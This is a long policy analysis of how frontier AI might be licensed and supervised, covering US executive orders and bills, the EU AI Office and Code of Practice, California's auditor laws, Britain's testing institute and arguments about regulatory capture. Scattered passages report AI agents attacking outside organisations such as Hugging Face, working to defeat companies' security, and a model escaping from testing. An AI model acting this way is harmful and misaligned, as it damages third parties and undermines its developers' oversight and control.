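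Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to build a model but not its weights. They expect that a licensing procedure with proper legal safeguards would be permissible even if courts did protect a model. A law that let the government keep AI research secret would face a much harder test, because courts presume that direct bans on publication are unconstitutional unless the government can show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

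A licence condition against releasing a particular model's weights is more likely to survive a court challenge than one against publishing a paper on how to train the model. But the paper might let others reproduce the model, so a government could win the case about the weights and still fail to stop the model's capabilities from spreading.

Mark and Scher think Congress would have to pass a new law to create a licensing system, because under the "major questions" doctrine courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic or political importance. They see slow agency rule-making as the largest legal obstacle to licensing, because developers may replace their models before officials finish writing the rules that cover them.

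The law would also have to state what right a developer has to build or release a model, and when that right begins. This matters most when a regulator revokes a licence, because a company that has built its business on a licence has a stronger claim to a fair hearing than an applicant does. But a regulator may need to stop a dangerous model within hours, so the law would probably have to allow a temporary suspension with a hearing soon afterwards.

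### What became of licensing?

Congress did not enact the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and the states that acted first chose lighter rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 on voluntary model sharing does not ban licensing, though it is often described as doing so. Section 3(c) of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite the section as authority for a licensing system, but Congress could still create one, and no executive order could prevent that. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, went further than the text when he claimed that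 the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing regime, according to California Insider.

The order asks officials to design a voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualify, using classified tests. A developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The scheme would not cover a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology.

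A legal commentary on Mondaq suggests that taking part may become almost compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could attract national-security scrutiny and damage its reputation. But the company could still legally release its model, whereas a licensing system would make release without a licence illegal.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it could evidently interrupt a release without a licensing law. But Anthropic had not needed permission to release the models, and export controls are meant to regulate foreign access, not to establish whether a model is safe.

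By autumn, several federal proposals would have given the government a clearer power to stop dangerous models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. In the House, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News) reports that the act would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

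Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft bill that gives the government a more limited power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington to stop a model. The judge could grant it only if it was foreseeable that the model might soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly injure over 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who told Bloomberg that the draft would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments".

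The difference between this power and a licence matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose tests cannot show whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. A strict licensing law would bar the developer from releasing the model because the developer has not shown that it is safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release it unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge that the danger was real and near. Developers of harmless models would avoid a long review, but a dangerous model would also be released if officials were slow or could not prove their case.

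Some people still want a full licensing system. The October 2026 Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* calls on Congress to establish public licensing, independent safety tests, liability and financial backstops before Anthropic, OpenAI or any other frontier developer sells shares to the public. It argues that compensation cannot repair a catastrophic harm, so the government needs the power to prevent one.

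## Who would write the safety standards?

Whether a government chooses registration or licences, somebody has to decide what a developer must do to comply. A legislature could require "adequate testing" for biological risks and leave the meaning of "adequate" to a technical committee. The developer's duty would then depend on the committee, since one might accept a multiple-choice quiz on virology and another might insist on an experiment with 200 volunteers.

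### From company practice to law

Anderljung and colleagues propose that developers first try out safety measures with academics and civil society. The measures that work would become best practices, then national and international standards, and eventually legal requirements. At a minimum, AI researchers, experts on AI ethics and safety, other academics and consumer representatives would take part. Governments would invite public comments, fund research, lend computing power to academics and help build up independent testing organisations. They could also require testing for the high-stakes systems they buy.

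This order lets people try out a requirement before it binds anyone, but it also means that companies write the first draft. For example, if leading developers have been giving outside testers one month with each new model, a committee will probably start from one month, and a member who wants six months will have to explain why.

### The candidates in 2023

Several bodies could have turned company practice into standards, but in 2023 none had a finished standard for the most advanced models.

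| Body | What it is | Legal force of its documents |
|---|---|---|
| NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology) | A US government agency with no power to regulate AI companies | None by themselves; its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary |
| CEN and CENELEC | European associations of national standards bodies | A company that follows certain of their standards can gain a legal presumption that it complies with EU law |
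| ISO and IEC | Their international counterparts | None, unless a government adopts them |
| Frontier Model Forum | The leading developers' own industry body | None; members decide what to follow |

CEN and CENELEC had the strongest position because of the EU's "New Approach" to product safety. Since the 1980s, EU product laws have set broad requirements and relied on standards for the technical details, such as what counts as "sufficiently robust". A company may depart from the standards, but it must then prove that its method satisfies the law. The European Commission had already asked the two bodies for standards to support the AI Act. That request concerned high-risk uses of AI, so the EU later needed a different procedure for general-purpose models.

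Voluntary international standards may also come to shape national laws. Anderljung and colleagues point out that members of the World Trade Organization have committed to using international standards in domestic regulation as far as possible.

### Why companies have an advantage

Many of the engineers who know how to train and test frontier models work for the developers, and a committee without them would know little about what is practicable. A committee that meets two days a month for three years takes up 72 working days of each member's time, not counting the time spent reading drafts. A large company can spare an employee for this more easily than a consumer group with five staff can. When a deadline is close, members who already have a working procedure can offer it as the text of the standard.

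European experience gives some support to this concern. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that more than half the members of the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI came from companies or consultancies. The count comes from a critic, and companies on a committee often disagree, so it doesn't prove that the standards favour them. The committee also missed the Commission's target of finishing the standards by the end of April 2025.

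The public has usually had to pay to read such standards, because standards bodies sell them. A parent who wanted to know the detailed safety rules for a toy, for example, had to buy the documents. Two non-profit organisations took the European Commission to court for free access to some of the toy standards. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in their favour, because standards of this kind form part of EU law.

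The usual reply is that officials would write worse standards on their own. They seldom know which safety methods work, and the methods keep changing. In 2023, developers usually trained chatbots to behave by using people's ratings of their answers. If a regulator had required that method for every model, a developer that later found a safer one would have had to use both or break the law.

### Principles first, rules later

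In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett and colleagues consider how to regulate frontier AI before anyone knows enough to write good rules. A principle might require that frontier systems be "safe and secure", while a rule would require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities with a named protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and make developers' obligations clearer, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they create more uncertainty for developers and more work for whoever enforces them.

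The choice is a matter of degree, and the answer can differ from one requirement to the next. For each one, a legislature would ask how specific it should be and who should make it specific. Schuett and colleagues apply this to nine safety practices, including red-teaming, the protection of model weights and the labelling of AI-generated material. They recommend that policymakers start by:

- making developers follow broad principles, with specific rules where these are already possible;
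- having regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers comply;
- urgently building up the regulators' own expertise and staff.

They expect the system to become more rule-based over time. A deadline for reporting incidents could be a rule from the first day because it doesn't depend on an unsettled scientific question, but a rule on the size of a biology experiment probably could not be written that early.

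Schuett and colleagues say this advice depends on several assumptions. They think the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are new. In their view, developers are best placed to improve those practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest. They assume that regulators have limited expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They accept that more rules might be preferable if these assumptions are wrong.

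The assumption that officials can judge developers' tests seems the most doubtful. An official needs access to the test and enough knowledge to argue with the people who ran it, even though it is often easier to spot a poor test than to design a good one. Suppose one developer tests for biological risk with 200 volunteers and another with a quiz, and both claim to have tested "adequately". A well-staffed supervisor would reject the quiz and, after seeing a dozen such assessments, could write a minimum requirement. A supervisor with three overworked officials might accept both tests, and the cheaper one would then become normal without any company breaking the law.

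Principles therefore suit a field with few developers and a supervisor who can demand reasons and reject bad ones. Without such a supervisor, the companies decide for themselves what counts as compliance. The assumption about uncertainty also fits OpenAI better than it fits a start-up that can't afford a large legal department.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The AI Act gives developers of the largest general-purpose models broad duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. No European standard explained how to do this, so the Act provided for a code of practice that would. The EU reversed the order in the July paper by passing the law first and working out the details afterwards.

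The Commission's AI Office began the drafting in September 2024. It appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the text, including Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, the July paper's lead author. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts. The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline and three weeks before the duties took effect.

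Unlike a standard that company employees draft in committee, this text had no developers among its writers. But developers had more contact with the people who wrote it, because the chairs held separate workshops for developers. In April 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave model developers privileged access while civil society had far less chance to speak.

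It is harder to show that the access changed the Code. An early draft included large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory would have to assess. The third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. The change benefited developers by removing a duty, but they may not have caused it. Some of the chairs, including Bengio and Anderljung, had worked on catastrophic risks and may have preferred a narrower list anyway.

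The Code's design also gave companies a bargaining advantage. Signing is voluntary, though a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A code that few developers sign is of little use, so drafters had to consider what the large companies would accept. Companies could refuse to sign, while consumer groups had no comparable threat. The drafters still did not give the companies everything they wanted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, objecting that the Code went beyond the Act.

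### What California gave to private auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that deal mainly with who may check AI companies. They don't specify what a model must achieve to pass. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, said that industry could not be left to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

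Bauer-Kahan's law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with California's Government Operations Agency before they sell or conduct an audit, from 1 January 2029, of the controls that a company needs to comply with the state's AI laws. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars auditors from checking their own work. It also bars a company's former employees from auditing anything they had material responsibility for there in the previous 12 months. Auditors may not take a job with the company while they are working on its audit, whereas an earlier version would have barred them from doing so for a year afterwards.

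The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations. The agency must publish criteria for choosing these organisations, which must show expertise in assessing AI risks. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers do not have to hire one of these organisations, or have any audit, before releasing a model.

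Private bodies would have had much more power under McNerney's original plan. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how legislators reduced it:

- At first, the state's Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify models. A developer with a certified model would have had a defence against lawsuits for injury or property damage.
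- The next version replaced that defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut.
- Later versions dropped certification and the legal protection, and proposed a state commission that would develop standards for assessing AI models.
- The enacted law has no commission. The agency must bring stakeholders together to help identify standards, but it has no duty to write a safety standard for models.

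Legislators also changed the definition of an audit. One version defined it as a check on whether a model met state law's minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. The enacted definition instead covers the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs for compliance. An auditor could therefore find that a company had followed all its procedures without judging whether those procedures made the model safe.

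That leaves the content of the standards largely to private organisations. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an organisation that applies for the higher tier proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency considers existing standards when it sets its criteria. Its working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency has to consult consumer groups and trade unions only "as appropriate". Under AB 1405, auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. California's earlier law, SB 53, requires each large developer to explain how its own safety framework takes account of national and international standards and industry practice. The company, the auditor and the state can therefore all refer to industry practice, and none of them has to decide how much testing is enough.

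Independence is also hard to secure when the work is expensive. Under SB 813, a company may pay the organisation that assesses it, as long as the fee is reasonable and doesn't depend on the result. A company that dislikes the result could still hire someone else next time. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's website, reports that the research organisation METR used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to investigate an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI supplied the credits free, and METR did the work with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

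Developers may want an audit anyway, because SB 813 makes it "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, says the phrase's exact meaning is unclear but suggests courts may count an audit in a company's favour. An audit could also hurt a company, since AB 1405 requires the auditor's report to list any deficiencies, and the company would have trouble explaining why it ignored them.

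OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

Nine days after signing them, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. It brings the deadline for the verifiers' criteria forward from January 2028 to May 2027 and asks for recommendations on tougher laws by 16 November 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports. One proposal would place verifiers inside the companies' laboratories.

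Another proposal would require outside verification of developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, the verification would follow standards that an independent verification organisation considers adequate. If California adopted that wording and developers still paid their verifiers, the private bodies they paid could decide which standards were good enough to satisfy the law.

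## Which body would supervise developers, and with what powers?

A developer can ignore a safety standard if nobody checks its work or has the power to penalise it. Anderljung and colleagues propose a supervisory authority to do both. They describe its powers in some detail, but decline in a footnote to say which new or existing agency should hold them.

### What the authority could do

Anderljung and colleagues take most of their examples from financial regulation.

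| Power | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding information | Officials see test results that the company would not publish | The company may leave things out |
| Inspecting sites | Officials can compare what a company wrote with what it does | Inspectors have to know what to look for |
| Ordering audits | Specialists check the company against an established safety framework | The auditor may depend on the company for work |
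| Publishing violations | Customers and investors learn who broke the rules, and how | Some customers won't care |
| Fining | Breaking the rules can cost more than following them | A rich company may simply pay |
| Barring a product or person from the market | Sales stop, or the executive responsible loses the job | Nobody can recall weights that others have copied |

An authority can use information, inspections and audits to find violations, and respond with publicity, fines and bans. Financial supervisors in the EU and the United States already publish their insider trading decisions, including the names of the people they penalise. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can also bar people from serving as directors or officers of public companies. A similar power over AI executives could matter a great deal, because shareholders pay a company's fine and the person who approved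 a model's release may lose nothing.

Anderljung and colleagues would reserve market bans for extreme cases, such as a company that causes billions of dollars in damage by repeatedly releasing models that help cybercriminals and ignoring the regulator's explicit instructions. A regulator that treated this example as the minimum for a ban would act far too late against a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

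A market ban also reduces the risk that developers will move abroad to escape regulation. If the rules cover every model that people in a country can use, a developer gains little by moving its offices.

### One case under three designs

Suppose a developer publicly promises not to release a model that helps more than 30 of 100 novices write workable instructions for growing a virus. Its new model helps 45, but a rival has just launched a product, so the developer releases the model anyway through an API. Two weeks later, an employee tells the authorities.

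If the licensing agency that Altman proposed had made the test a condition of the licence, the release would be illegal. The agency could order the developer to withdraw the model without showing that anyone had been hurt.

The independent oversight body in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have a harder case, because the framework sets no pass mark and the developer did run a test. Unless officials had already written a pass mark into their rules, they would have to argue that a company that ignores its own test results has no real programme for managing risk.

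Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2023, preferred to start with existing law. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," she said. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it would have a fairly strong case against a developer that broke a public promise. Without the promise, it would probably have to show that releasing the model was "unfair", meaning that the release was likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that the benefits didn't outweigh. The possibility that a third party will use the model to make a pathogen is very different from the usual consumer complaint. A developer that promised nothing would therefore be safer from the FTC than one that published a safety policy.

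The British government also relied on existing regulators in its March 2023 white paper. Each would apply shared principles in its own field, because the government thought that AI's risks depended mainly on how people used it. The medicines regulator could act if a model were part of a medical device, but no regulator would clearly be responsible for a general chatbot that explains how to grow a virus.

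Under the remaining design, a central body of experts would help existing regulators. The white paper proposed a modest version, a central government function to monitor and assess how regulation was working. Guha and colleagues suggest an office of AI policy experts within the US executive branch, inspired by the former congressional Office of Technology Assessment. If such a body had testers, it could repeat the developer's experiment, tell the FTC whether the result was sound, and warn companies that make DNA to order. It could not order the developer to withdraw the model, and the regulators it advised could do so only if they already had that power.

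### Would one AI regulator duplicate the others?

Guha and colleagues count at least eight federal agencies that already regulate some use of AI. The FDA oversees medical devices, the Department of Transportation handles self-driving cars, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission examines hiring tools. Others cover housing, consumer credit, product safety, advertising and investment advice. A single AI regulator would have to take over parts of this work or coordinate with all of these agencies, and it would know less about each field than they do. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), an earlier brief by the same researchers, warns of "redundant, ambiguous, or conflicting jurisdiction".

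They also doubt that reorganising the government would help. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who compared presidents' reorganisations to fad diets, "with about the same results".

This objection is strongest against an agency that would regulate all AI. An agency that dealt only with severe risks from the most capable models could leave hiring tools and loan decisions to the bodies that understand them. It would also duplicate little, since none of the eight agencies decides whether a developer may release a general-purpose model.

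A narrow agency could still conflict with the others. If hospitals had built a diagnostic device using the model in the example, the AI agency might want the model withdrawn that day, while the FDA might fear for patients who depended on the device. Congress would have to specify in advance which agency decides.

Guha and colleagues would rather begin with reports of harmful incidents and with private audits under public oversight. Their model for the audits is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The board sets standards for financial auditors and inspects their work, and the SEC supervises the board. Researchers have found that the inspections improved audits, but the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2022.

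An AI version of the board would give auditors a reason to report the failed test in the example, because it could penalise an auditor who overlooked it. Another body would still need the power to stop the release.

### Wheeler's agency without licences

In a Brookings article, Tom Wheeler called Altman's proposal "two-thirds of the right idea". He would keep the safety standards and the new agency but drop the licence. He points to broadcasting licences, which were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices. According to Wheeler, the industry gradually got these obligations weakened or removed, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them. He concludes that licensing alone is not effective oversight, especially if it covers only the largest developers.

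Wheeler's agency would enforce standards for the effects of all AI products, large or small. He illustrates this with Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required the toy to meet limits on the signal but did not tell the manufacturer how to design it. Wheeler's agency would bring companies, government and civil society together to agree on acceptable effects, then approve the resulting standards and punish violations. He would also require developers of the most powerful models to have testers look for dangers, which he notes can be done without licensing.

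An inspector can measure a toy's radio signal before anyone buys the toy, but the worst effects of an AI model may appear only after somebody misuses it. In the example, Wheeler's agency could act before a disaster only if its standard counted the help a model gave novices in a test as an effect. The agency might also learn of the release only when the public did, because the developer would not need its permission.

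Wheeler's experience at the FCC is a reason for caution about new agencies as well as licences. The FCC was a specialised regulator with its own experts, but broadcasters' public obligations still weakened over time. Companies could also press an agency that enforced standards to weaken them.

### Staff, pay and independence

Any of these bodies would need people who can tell a good safety test from a poor one. Guha and colleagues report that fewer than 1 per cent of new American PhDs in AI entered public service in 2022. A new agency would compete for the same few people and might hire them away from regulators that already have too few.

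AI companies can usually pay specialists much more than a government can. An agency that hired 150 specialists at a total cost of $400,000 each would need $60 million a year, four times the whole budget of CAISI, the federal testing body. Six large developers could cover this with an annual fee of $10 million each. The fee would make the agency less dependent on yearly votes in Congress, but its managers might hesitate to shut down a company that paid a sixth of its specialists' salaries.

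To guard against regulatory capture, Anderljung and colleagues suggest relying on independent experts, involving many interest groups in rule-making, and rotating officials between jobs. They would also consider making former officials wait before working for a company they had regulated. A two-year wait would make officials less likely to try to please a future employer, but might also put off an engineer considering a short spell in government.

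An agency's independence from politicians is also hard to secure. Guha and colleagues recall that Congress let the FTC's funding lapse after a controversy over advertising to children. An agency that announced a ban on a popular model could face similar retaliation.

Politicians might also use the agency for their own purposes. Anderljung and colleagues see "real potential for abuse" by narrow political interests and by corrupt or authoritarian regimes. For instance, a government could threaten to withdraw a chatbot that criticised it, claiming that the chatbot was unsafe. They ask which institution should hold the power, what checks it needs and how little power would be enough, but leave these questions open.

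A legislature could limit the danger by listing the harms that justify a ban, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and leaving political opinions off the list. It could also make the agency publish its reasons and let companies appeal to a court. A determined government could still get around these limits, but it would have more trouble hiding that it was doing so.

### The European Union's AI Office

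The EU has gone furthest towards a specialised supervisor. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them in the EU, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its global turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent is €600 million. The AI Office could also demand a model's test results.

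The EU's AI Office began by sending companies formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received them.

In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first test of the rules. The office had found the companies' earlier voluntary explanations insufficient, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*. A body without legal powers could only have asked again. By 15 October the office had announced no finding or penalty.

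The investigation may also show how early the office can step in. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face attack. The companies could challenge that reading in court.

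The EU's enforcement office draws on a panel of outside scientists that includes Yoshua Bengio. It shares some work with national regulators. Both enforce the ban on AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Britain's testers without legal powers

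The UK's AI Security Institute has experts but no legal right to examine a model. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining frontier models. The institute had resumed its tests by October 2026. In the example, it could test the model if the developer agreed, and could tell ministers what it found, but it could not stop the release.

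Narayan asked companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

On 18 November a House of Commons committee called for a law to change this. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including no statutory access to models and no "power to stop". Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that the committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could pause risky training, prohibit a release and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks society should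 accept, the institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules.

Developers may speak more openly under this arrangement, because the testers can't fine them. Ministers would also have to answer to Parliament for the level of risk they accept. But the regulator would need enough experts of its own to understand the institute's evidence, and the two bodies would compete to hire them.

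### State laws and a federal promise

In the United States, states have created most of the binding duties for frontier developers. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, lets the state's Attorney General sue a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 1 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. The developer in the example might have to pay it, but SB 53 gives officials no power to withdraw the model. New York plans to create an office inside its financial regulator, a compromise between setting up a new agency and using an existing one.

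The federal government has mostly asked companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control that each company promises to establish:

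- monitoring of its models during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord is voluntary and provides for no government auditor or common testing method. In the example, the outside auditor might well discover the failed test and tell the board committee. But if the committee accepted the release, the accord would give no official the power to overrule that decision.

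Guha and colleagues describe how an audit can mean little when the company being audited controls it. HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit, but the company appears to have severely limited what the auditors examined. Anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The accord's measures could later become law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

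Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner want an official supervisor instead. Mills reports that their bill, introduced on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At the maximum rate, a developer that left the model in the example on sale for a year could owe about $91 million for a single violation.

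## Did industry involvement bias the proposals?

Many of the people who proposed rules for frontier AI worked for companies the rules would cover. Eight of the July paper's 24 authors list an affiliation with an AI company: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI, a research lab run by the company Cohere. A ninth, Yonadav Shavit, worked on the paper while an independent contractor for OpenAI.

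Some industry employees had leading roles in the proposals. Anderljung and colleagues credit three people with a significant contribution that included writing and research, and two of them, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI. According to a note under the author list, authorship implies neither agreement with every claim nor endorsement by an author's employer, but readers can't tell from the note which authors, if any, disagreed with which claims.

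The other 15 authors came mostly from universities and policy institutes. None of the 24 lists an affiliation with a consumer group, a trade union or a civil rights organisation, although the paper recommends that consumer representatives help write safety standards.

### Three different charges

Critics often put several complaints under the name "regulatory capture", and each needs its own evidence.

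| Charge | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies wanted rules that would keep rivals out | They backed rules that cost rivals more, and resisted help for small developers | They backed rules that cost themselves more |
| Shared expertise and funding narrowed the options | Drafts lost an option after company authors objected to it | Researchers with no company ties reached the same conclusions separately |
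| Talk of future danger diverted attention from present duties | Lawmakers dropped a duty on current products in favour of a plan for future ones | Lawmakers passed both |

In the classic model of regulatory capture, which George Stigler published in 1971, established companies support strict rules, such as licensing, because the rules keep out new competitors. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years.

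Later researchers also count rules that are too weak as capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. This excludes good rules that companies persuaded officials to adopt, and bad rules that officials devised without industry influence. The July paper is a proposal, not a policy, so it cannot itself be a case of capture under this definition, but it could contribute to one.

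AI regulation is prone to capture by industry. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, companies that know much more than their regulators, and resources concentrated in a few hands.

### The accusations of 2023

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and once taught Altman, told The Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". He said lobbyists used this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open development. Business Insider reports that Ng thought this could lead to licensing and crush innovation. He accepted that some rules might be necessary, but wanted them to be thoughtful.

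Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" in a post of 29 October 2023, quoted by DailyAI. He feared that a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control people's "entire digital diet". He put Yoshua Bengio in a separate group who were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. According to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023), LeCun also said that hypothetical dangers were drawing attention away from real ones, such as the exploitation of workers.

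Both men reasoned largely from what the companies stood to gain, and the same reasoning applies to LeCun's employer, Meta. It released its models openly, so it had a lot to lose from rules on open release, though LeCun's accusation of capture could still be correct. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusations of capture that seem to serve the accuser's own interests, and they include LeCun among their examples.

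The July paper partly fits the accusation. It treats licensing as an option and urges caution about open release, which would have disadvantaged Meta more than OpenAI or Google DeepMind. No author lists Meta as an affiliation. But the paper also suggests exempting all models below a high compute threshold and subsidising smaller companies, and a company that wanted to shut out start-ups would have had little reason to agree to either. If the proposal favoured anyone, it favoured companies that kept their model weights private over rich rivals that released theirs.

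The technology industry's lobbying history is also an argument against the charge. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator for other reasons, describes the industry as "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition" in recent decades. Large firms have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. The paper predicts that other groups would also put pressure on a regulator, such as lawyers, universities and media companies whose incomes AI threatens.

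### What 17 interviews found

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts, most of them American, were academics, people at think tanks and advocacy groups, and one current and one former congressional staffer. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer first asked open questions about policy goals, then showed the experts a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

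| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that regulation would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings and dinners with lawmakers |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs, or lending them computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Disclosing less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
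| Status | 7 | Officials who defer to engineers or want to be close to a famous chief executive |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles |

Most of the experts feared that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them were doubtful. One said that developers were not aiming for regulatory barriers at the time because they had not yet turned their models into successful businesses. The other said that the idea of such barriers "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs billions of dollars.

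The former congressional staffer described a subtler motive. A large company may want the law to require what it already does, because it then avoids new costs while its competitors have to catch up. This motive is directly relevant to the July proposal, which would turn company practices into standards and eventually into legal duties.

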